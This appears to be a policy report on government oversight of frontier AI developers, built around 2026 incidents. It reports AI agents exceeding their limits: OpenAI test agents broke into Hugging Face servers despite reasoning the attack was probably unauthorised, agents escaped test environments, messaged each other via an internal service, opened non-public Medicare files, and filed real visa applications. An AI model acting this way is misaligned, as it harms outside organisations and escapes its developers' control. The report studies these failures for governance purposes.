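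METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, August 26. Some agents reasoned that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway. They also misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test, so the attack did not improve their results.

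The break-in lasted from Saturday, July 11, to Monday, July 13. Hugging Face caught it with its own monitoring, shut the intruders out and rebuilt the affected machines. It announced the attack on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company blamed an autonomous AI system but could not identify the model or its owner. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

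OpenAI began investigating on July 19 after an alert about unusual activity on its own network. A day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same attack. OpenAI told the public on July 21. By its own account, it learned that its agents were responsible nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face had gone public.

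There is some dispute about when OpenAI made the connection. Two people told Reuters that it did so after reading the July 16 announcement, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. That could put the date up to four days earlier. OpenAI said the Reuters story contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. An investigator with the power to demand internal messages could settle the question.

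OpenAI stopped the tests soon after the July 19 alert and halted all training and use of the research model on July 25. On July 29, 18 days after the attack began, it found and shut down another version from the same family.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, agents in training got onto the internet without permission and left messages for each other. An internal team noticed both the access and the messages. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI repaired it, and testing resumed on July 7, four days before the attack on Hugging Face.

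The managers who handled the crash did not know about the message board or did not understand why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it weeks before. The September 11 commission found the same kind of failure among government agencies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of the signs could have prompted an earlier response, but says this is easier to see in hindsight. Its staff were also dealing with behaviour that had no close precedent.

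The June 27 decision, made 14 days before the attack began, was still a mistake given what was known at the time. Responders had already connected the suspicious activity to a hacking test, and OpenAI would have lost little by stopping one test.

### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI (2026) announced that the company had hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings and that its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood to its offices for a total of six days. They took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments.

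OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. When they complained that the records were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more. METR calls the company very forthcoming and says it removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

But OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. The researchers' remit excluded the company's handling of the incident and its planned fixes, so no independent party has publicly assessed the decision of June 27. The researchers also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and they admit this influenced some of their judgements. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, because three people could not read them all.

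METR has since called for more thorough independent investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

After a plane crash, the manufacturer's engineers help the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigate, because the board would struggle to understand the aircraft without them. But the board sets the scope of the investigation, can subpoena evidence and reaches its own conclusions. The US had a weaker equivalent for hacking, the Cyber Safety Review Board, until the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

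Three outsiders learned a great deal about the Hugging Face attack in six days. Even CAISI, with a few dozen staff, could probably have spared three people. A public investigation of this kind would therefore need a legal right of access more than it would need a large agency.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

An OpenAI agent opened non-public files in Australia's Medicare statistics portal on June 18, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after it happened.

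OpenAI's delays in discovering and reporting the intrusion add up to those 84 days. If it found out on August 1, it took 44 days to discover the intrusion and another 40 to report it. If it found out on August 31, it took 74 days to discover it and ten to report it. Even ten days is more than three times the 72 hours that EU law allows a company for reporting a breach of personal data. That law would not have applied here, since investigators found no breach of patient records, but it gives an idea of what regulators consider prompt.

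| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion began | July 11 | June 18 |
| OpenAI learned its agent was responsible | 9 days later | 44 to 74 days later |
| OpenAI then told the victim | the same day | 10 to 40 days later |
| Total delay | 9 days | 84 days |

Other developers have also been slow to notice or confirm incidents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, reports that one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had carried out a break-in in May. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents doing unauthorised things in training or testing, and about half affected someone outside the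 company. The author counts more than 80 cases, but his company benefits when businesses worry about such incidents.

### What governments knew and could have ordered

Hugging Face had reported the July attack to law enforcement by the time it published its announcement on the 16th. American authorities therefore knew about the attack within five days of its start, but they did not know whose agents had carried it out. The FBI declined to comment to Fox Business. In its account of its initial response, OpenAI names CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood and several affected companies but no government agency. Neither company has said that officials at CAISI or the NSA helped to contain the agents.

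Criminal law is a poor fit for an attack that no human intended. The FBI could have investigated the Hugging Face breach and asked a court for a warrant. But the main American hacking law punishes people who intentionally break into computers, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. When the facts came out, it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

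Other agencies had little authority to give orders. CISA can direct federal agencies, but not private companies, to secure their networks. The Commerce Department could have demanded information under the Defense Production Act, or sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. Such a letter would mainly have kept foreign employees away from the research model, since the public had no access to it. No agency had clear power to halt a dangerous test or inspect the computers running it.

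Australia had even fewer options. It apparently learned of the intrusion into its portal from OpenAI, long after the agent had finished its task. Officials could secure the website and open an investigation, but they would have needed OpenAI's cooperation or American help to get evidence from the company's servers. The government has since proposed new legislation. A duty to report could have shortened the time OpenAI took to tell Australia once it knew of the intrusion, but not the time before it knew. Better monitoring of the portal, which was the Australian government's responsibility, might have revealed the intrusion on the day it happened.

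### Inquiries by Congress and the FTC

On July 31, ten days after OpenAI's announcement, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked the company for a briefing but did not subpoena it. Their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), expressed concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice the attack while it was happening. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened his own inquiry into the attack.

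The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Because the commission can compel companies to hand over documents, its inquiry is potentially the most powerful of the three. But the FTC's usual work is protecting consumers, and it can take years to finish a case.

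### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 75 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Jay Clayton leads it, and the other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

Within days, the Force had an incident to deal with. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, had found the real form on a State Department website. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, but the department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Its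 leaders later warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The Force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. According to the White House, the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules. It therefore relies on informal pressure to back its warning about late reports, though developers had seen in June how the administration could act when displeased.

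Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, is in charge of designing a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop in May, had defined incident reporting as formal notice to a designated government body. The administration did not put anyone in charge of creating such a channel until October, three months after the attack. The deadlines that officials and companies agreed to on December 3, as CNA reported them, cover auditors and internal controls but not incident reports.

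The Pentagon is an odd choice to receive these reports. It has the technical staff and can handle secrets, but it also buys AI and was in court with Anthropic for much of 2026. A company may hesitate to describe its failures to a customer or an opponent in court. Aviation has a similar problem, so pilots send confidential reports of near-accidents to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could punish them.

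### Voluntary guidance for developers

The day after the Force's first meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance for developers, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). CAISI wrote NIST's part. Slides from a NIST workshop show that NIST and CAISI had been planning guidance on AI incidents before the attack.

The document contains ten voluntary practices, from limiting what agents can reach to notifying the government. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or security, even if the incident affects nobody outside the company. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident. The agencies left a common severity scale for future work, although companies would need one to know which incidents are urgent.

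By this definition, OpenAI would have had a control incident to report when its agents first got onto the internet without permission in late May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face. The guidance also excludes cases in which an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, because it counts these as instructed actions. TechRadar's contributor objects to this exclusion and to the guidance being written mainly for developers, when the victims are usually other organisations. Businesses and public agencies need advice on how to spot someone else's agent in their systems.

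### The Justice Department task force

The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memo dated October 13 and announced it on November 5. Its job is to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend priorities, advise on legislation and deal with the Super Intelligence Force on the department's behalf. Members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. The law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) points out that prosecutors may have to notify the task force before opening an investigation or bringing charges, which could slow them down.

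The memo is mainly about people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents, organised criminals and fraudsters. It is less useful for dealing with AI agents that cause harm without anyone's instructions. The task force also absorbed an earlier group the department created to challenge state AI laws, and it is supposed to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors can coordinate cases while opposing new rules, but a company whose AI agents cause an accident has little reason to expect the task force to ask for stricter ones.

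### Whether the companies coped without the state

The events of July offer good evidence for the view that the companies managed well. Hugging Face found the intruders, locked them out and informed the public within five days of the first break-in. OpenAI told the victim on the day it made the connection and published a detailed report 36 days after its first announcement. By comparison, the Cyber Safety Review Board took about nine months to report on the 2023 hack of Microsoft's email service. Officials could also have made things worse. Given the Fable 5 order, they could plausibly have cut off millions of GPT-5.6 users over an attack driven mostly by a model the public never had.

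When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. A government agency could help in such cases by vouching for victims of serious attacks, so that developers immediately give them access to less restricted models. This would require a list of contacts and some planning, but no new powers over developers.

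OpenAI's conduct in the Medicare case is much harder to defend. Hugging Face had already gone public when OpenAI admitted to the July attack, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. Nobody had publicised the Medicare intrusion in Australia, and OpenAI took between ten and 40 days to tell the victim. Two cases cannot prove that publicity made the difference, and OpenAI may have needed time to check what its agent had done. But a victim that has not noticed an intrusion depends entirely on the developer to report it honestly and quickly.

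The state did not act in either case, and this mattered most before the attack on Hugging Face. In May 2026 agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all went beyond their limits, and no outside body could see the pattern. A central office could have warned these and other companies that agents were getting out of their test environments. But it would have needed reports to do so, and Google took months to confirm what had happened in its own case.

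A duty to report would help most if it forced companies to pass information up to their senior managers. If the law had required a senior OpenAI executive to sign a report in late May, the managers who restarted testing in July would probably have known about the message board. The government would also have needed staff who could recognise the danger in such a report, and the authority to stop the tests if OpenAI did not.

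## Laws that give governments power over frontier AI developers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, has been able to demand a frontier developer's records, test its models and fine it for refusing to cooperate. The Commission's AI Office does this work. The powers took effect three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began. Britain's testing institute has no such powers, and American agencies have had to rely on laws on exports and defence production.

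The Commission's powers come from the AI Act of 2024, which covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. This includes American developers such as OpenAI and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek.

### What developers must tell the AI Office

The Act calls models like GPT and Claude general-purpose AI models. Every company that offers one must document it, publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting rule. Developers of these models must deal with risks of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI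 models under the microscope* (2026). They must also report serious incidents.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes when officials should hear about a new model. The developer notifies the AI Office once it expects a training run to cross the threshold. It also submits its safety framework and a report on the model's tests and safeguards. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the developer can take up to 15 more business days. No official has to approve the model before its release. The Commission should therefore know months ahead that a frontier model is coming, but it may not see evidence of the model's dangers until customers are already using it.

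Many of these details come from a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way. The Code often lets companies choose the safeguards they consider "appropriate", the same loose wording that Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' own frameworks. But companies that sign must justify their choices to a regulator.

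The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from the day they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the five-day period would have started only after that discovery.

### From an alert to a fine

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can start the process by sending a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. A simple majority of members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so a full panel needs 31 votes. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

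Insiders can warn the AI Office too. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for engineers, contractors and others who work with a developer, and a separate one for companies that build products on someone else's model. The public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers.

The AI Office can also act without an alert, and the usual first step is a request for information. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's text, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending the request.

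If the answers are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* in the European Commission's text requires the office to consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states. The Commission can then request access to the model through an API (the connection other software uses to send a model questions) or by other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

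After that, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's text, it can require measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The article does not set that condition for a recall, although a recall without any testing would be hard to defend in court. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. The White House had no such procedure for the promises companies made in 2023.

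The Act describes all these measures as requests, but a company that refuses one risks a fine. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian summary of reporting by Politico, lists three grounds for a fine: withholding information, refusing access to a model and failing to carry out the measures. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

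The Commission can't send its own officers to switch off a computer. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a legal scholar's point that it must rely on national authorities for physical coercion, though the Commission can itself punish a refusal to comply.

This procedure is much fairer to companies than the letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, because the Commission must give reasons for requesting access and a company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. But Commerce acted within about a day, and the articles on general-purpose models contain no emergency procedure. If a model on the market suddenly proved dangerous, the Commission would have to rely on the developer to act until the formal steps were complete.

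### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, dates them to Monday, August 24, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but that was a Saturday, so August 24 is more likely.

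One set of the Commission's questions covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The Commission did not at first name any recipients, but AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic among them. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore such a request about some other kinds of AI system, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to answer.

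On July 31, two days before the Commission gained these powers, one of its officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told it about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies already had a duty to report, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking it. They may have briefed officials because of that duty, or because they expected the same officials to have enforcement powers soon.

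The reports did not give the Commission a full picture. On November 6 it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

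Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, based on unnamed sources, reports that the Commission plans to open formal cases against both companies, perhaps not until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. It has therefore not yet used its powers to evaluate models, recall them or impose fines against the two companies with the best-known incidents.

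Any case would have to deal with the Act's general exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The New York Times called this a murky area for enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That argument looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to customers, than for the research model it never planned to release. If the exemption applies to both, the most powerful AI law in force does not cover the stage of development at which most of the 2026 incidents happened.

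### The AI Office's staff

About 35 to 40 people supervise the most capable models for the whole EU. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites an estimate of about 35 by the AI researcher Théophile Touzet. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the number at 36, and tportal puts it at 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 people as an addition to the AI Office, but they are probably the same group. These figures count everyone in the unit, so the number who can test a frontier model themselves is likely smaller.

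The whole AI Office has about 145 employees, up from 125 in late 2025, but most of them do other work, such as promoting AI in industry. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. METR has about 30 staff and studies almost only the risks from AI agents, while the EU unit has to cover biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks as well as manipulation.

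Hiring has been slow, and the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The director of the AI Office ran it alongside her other duties. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an official with a doctorate in neuroscience and a career in telecommunications policy, but no direct experience in AI safety. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at UK AISI. They also find it unclear where the AI Office will get the computing power to test frontier models, whereas UK AISI has priority access to national supercomputers.

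A small office can still do useful work if other people do most of the testing. The Act requires developers to have outside experts test their most capable models, and the Commission can hire its own experts. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. But the office still needs staff who can notice when a developer's report leaves out an unfavourable result. In an open letter, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, such as how much computing a model used.

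Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, thinks enforcement is already too slow. Others worry about which risks it targets. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its effort on the risks in the headlines.

The Commission also has to consider how the US government would respond to enforcement. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, fears the Trump administration would treat enforcement as an attack on American business. A fine on OpenAI might therefore lead to a trade dispute that costs Europe more than the fine brings in. Even with more staff, this risk could keep the Commission from using the strongest measures in the Act.

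### Transparency laws in American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The last duty is unusual because it covers unreleased models. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

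A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law counts a loss of control as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But that part excludes tests designed to provoke such deception and requires evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe, so lawyers could still be disputing whether it applies long after the 15-day deadline.

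New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

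Illinois has its own measure on frontier developers, SB 315. Each additional state with such a measure gives companies another set of definitions and deadlines to follow, and strengthens their case for a single federal law. It also reduces the chance that the public loses all legal protection because one governor changes position.

California and New York can punish a company for hiding information, but neither state's law lets officials test a model or keep it off the market. The maximum fine of $1 million is only 0.005 percent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 3 percent. The state penalties may work mainly by embarrassing companies that mislead the public. State officials also lack the federal government's classified intelligence and weapons expertise, so they may struggle to judge the reports they receive.

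### Australia's proposed regulator

On November 10, 2026, Australia's government announced that it would introduce mandatory safety and security rules for frontier developers, two months after it learned that an OpenAI agent had got into its Medicare statistics portal. Companies operating in Australia would have to report incidents promptly and let independent evaluators examine their models, and a new AI safety regulator would enforce these duties. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, explains that a parliamentary committee had recommended much of this to the prime minister in October. None of the 46 recommendations in the committee's final report changes the law by itself, and the new regulator does not exist yet.

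The committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Amodei offered something similar in September, but a company can withdraw such an offer, whereas the Australian proposal would make access a legal duty. Almost all frontier developers train their models abroad, so the committee suggests they could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. A small regulator would then not have to repeat other countries' tests, but Australia would depend on institutes that may not have the legal right to access a model.

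To address companies' reluctance to report, the committee would also stop regulators from penalising a company using information the law requires it to give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise the company for what they found. This resembles the confidential system for pilots' reports of near-accidents, and it might have encouraged OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. However, a careless developer could report a failure partly to make the failure harder to punish.

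### The draft Great American AI Act

The most detailed federal plan for auditing frontier developers is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They had not introduced it when Transformer described it in July 2026. The bill would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would authorise $100 million for it. CAISI would license and oversee private organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

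This is close to the private oversight system Dean Ball favours, with the competent public office that Winter and Bullock say such a system needs. It also improves on the White House Accord, under which companies choose auditors who need no government licence. An auditor that could lose its licence for careless work would have a reason to resist pressure from the company paying it. But if a developer can release a model despite an auditor's warning, the warning matters only if it reaches someone with more authority.

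The draft faced opposition because it would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept. Obernolte and Trahan have since tried to pass parts of it separately. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so any new version would probably have to leave states more power to regulate AI. The American AI Security Act, the November bill that would give the NSA compulsory access to new models, goes much further but is also only a proposal.

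| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Australian proposals | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with enforcement since August 2 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Announced, no law yet | Draft |
| Who receives or demands information | The Commission can demand it | Emergency services office receives reports | New state office receives reports | New regulator | Licensed auditors |
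| Who may test a model | AI Office or its experts | No one | No one | Independent evaluators | Licensed auditors |
| Who may stop a release | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | No one | No one | Undecided | No one |
| Who imposes penalties | The Commission, up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | Courts, at the attorney general's request, up to $1 million per violation | Courts, at the attorney general's request, up to $3 million for repeat violations | Undecided | Undecided |
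| Staff | About 35 to 40 in the safety unit | No testing team | Office being set up | None yet | CAISI, now a few dozen |

### The case that existing law is enough

Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, thinks the United States already has most of the laws it needs. In a CNBC interview on September 30, he said that consumer-protection and product-liability law, along with the Justice Department and other agencies, could deal with harms from AI, Asianet Newsable reports. Reviewing existing laws is part of the Force's charter, so his view may become its official conclusion.

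There is a good case for this view. A judge in a liability case doesn't need to predict which models will be dangerous, because the harm has already happened, and both sides can call experts. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, and usually knows how to do that better than any official. General laws also don't go out of date when training methods change, as the cost threshold in SB 1047 would have. And people can sue without the government first having to recruit AI testers.

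Regulators and courts can also use existing law before a trial. The Federal Trade Commission is already demanding answers from developers, and a court can order a company to stop a harmful practice. Existing law may well be enough for many harms from AI, such as fraud or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. It could also handle an incident like the July attack, since Hugging Face knew what had happened, could count its costs and could have sued OpenAI for them.

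Liability works less well when the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that does $1 trillion in damage, and that the developer is worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. A $500 million safeguard that removed the risk would therefore cost shareholders more than it saved them, even though it would prevent $1 billion in expected damage. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but it would take a new law.

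Liability is also hard to prove, especially for attacks with biological weapons. Victims or their families would have to show that a particular model made a difference to an attacker who probably also used textbooks, scientific papers and other models. Courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime. Even if the families won, the verdict would come years after the epidemic.

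The theft of model weights may not lead to a lawsuit. The developer is the victim, and if the thief is a foreign intelligence service, it will not appear in an American court. Members of the public might have no claim against the developer until someone used the stolen model to hurt them, and by then it would be hard to trace the attack to weak security at one company.

Criminal law is poorly suited to accidents caused by AI agents, as the July attack showed, and it does little to warn officials of a danger. Prosecutors were able to charge Larry Wayne Harris, who bought plague bacteria by mail, with ordinary fraud, but officials could not learn from the case who else had the bacteria.

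Clayton compared his approach to aviation and to his time running the Securities and Exchange Commission, where officials promoted an industry and protected the public at the same time. Neither industry relied on general law. Congress passed specific laws that require something of companies before anyone gets hurt. In 1926 it told the Commerce Department to certify aircraft and license pilots, and since the 1930s companies have generally had to register with the federal government before selling shares to the public. In 1996, after a fatal airline crash in Florida, Congress also decided that the aviation regulator should stop promoting the industry. Clayton could fairly reply that aviation had been developing for more than 20 years before the first of these laws, though a crash in those years could kill only the people on board and a few on the ground.

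New laws can also leave these problems unsolved. California's rule on loss of control applies only after someone has been hurt. The EU's powers are better suited to harm that comes before any lawsuit, because the Commission can test a model when it suspects a risk and have it withdrawn. But a withdrawal applies only to the European market, so someone elsewhere could still use the model to attack a European hospital.

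## Recruiting and preparing technical staff

An agency with the legal right to test a model also needs staff who can run the test. The small teams at the EU's AI Office and CAISI compete for staff with companies that pay several times as much. Slow hiring, security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules also keep out experts who would accept a government salary.

### The skills a government needs

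An evaluator has to get past a model's safeguards and design tasks that show what it can do. Someone then has to judge whether the result matters. A machine-learning engineer may not know whether a model's answer about a virus is standard textbook material or explains the step where most amateurs fail, so evaluators need to work with biologists and hackers. Protecting model weights takes people who know how spies and disloyal employees steal data. Incident responders must be able to read an AI agent's logs, work out what it did and cut off its access, possibly while the agent is still running.

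*Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, draws on interviews with officials and outside experts about who could help in an AI emergency. Interviewees said that very few people have outstanding skills in both AI and a second field such as biology. In a crisis, these people can translate between specialists who wouldn't have time to learn each other's language. American cyber agencies have many skilled hackers but few people who can manage a project that combines hacking with AI.

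Responding to incidents at any hour also takes several people per post. A week has 168 hours and an employee works about 40 of them, so one post staffed day and night takes at least four people, or about five allowing for holidays. A desk with two people always on duty would need about ten, which is nearly half of the slightly over 20 staff that a think tank counted at CAISI in late 2025.

### Pay in government and at AI companies

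In 2025, UK AISI advertised salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 a year, or roughly $86,000 to $193,000. About half of the top figure was an allowance for technical skills, which let the institute pay far more than a normal civil-service salary.

CAISI has a similar upper limit. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), an America First Policy Institute paper, puts the highest salary for almost all federal technical jobs at $195,200 in 2025. Awards and bonuses could raise the total to $250,600, and the government's personnel office can approve more for a few critical positions.

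Mahmood compares these limits with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. That figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay, usually including shares. Job advertisements suggest that senior safety jobs pay a similar amount. In December 2025, OpenAI offered $555,000 plus shares for a head of preparedness to lead its work on the dangerous abilities of its models.

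The top salaries at the two institutes are almost the same, so pay alone can't explain why UK AISI has more than three times as many people. Its larger budget is an obvious reason. British technology companies also tend to pay less than American ones, so a London engineer usually gives up less by joining the government.

Some experts accept a large pay cut because they believe in the work, though Collin Burns's removal from CAISI may have made that choice look riskier.

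### How many specialists three budgets would support

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, and the House bill would authorise $20 million a year. According to FedScoop, Representative Obernolte told a July hearing that CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million. None of these figures comes with a published staffing plan, so any estimate of how many staff they would fund is rough.

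If a specialist earns $190,000 a year, and benefits, computing, equipment, office space and support staff add $210,000, each specialist costs the government $400,000 a year. Paying specialists $500,000 to match the median at AI companies would raise that to $710,000 if the other costs stayed the same.

| Annual budget | Specialists at government pay ($400,000 each) | Specialists at industry pay ($710,000 each) |
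|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 25 | 14 |
| $20 million | 50 | 28 |
| $100 million | 250 | 140 |

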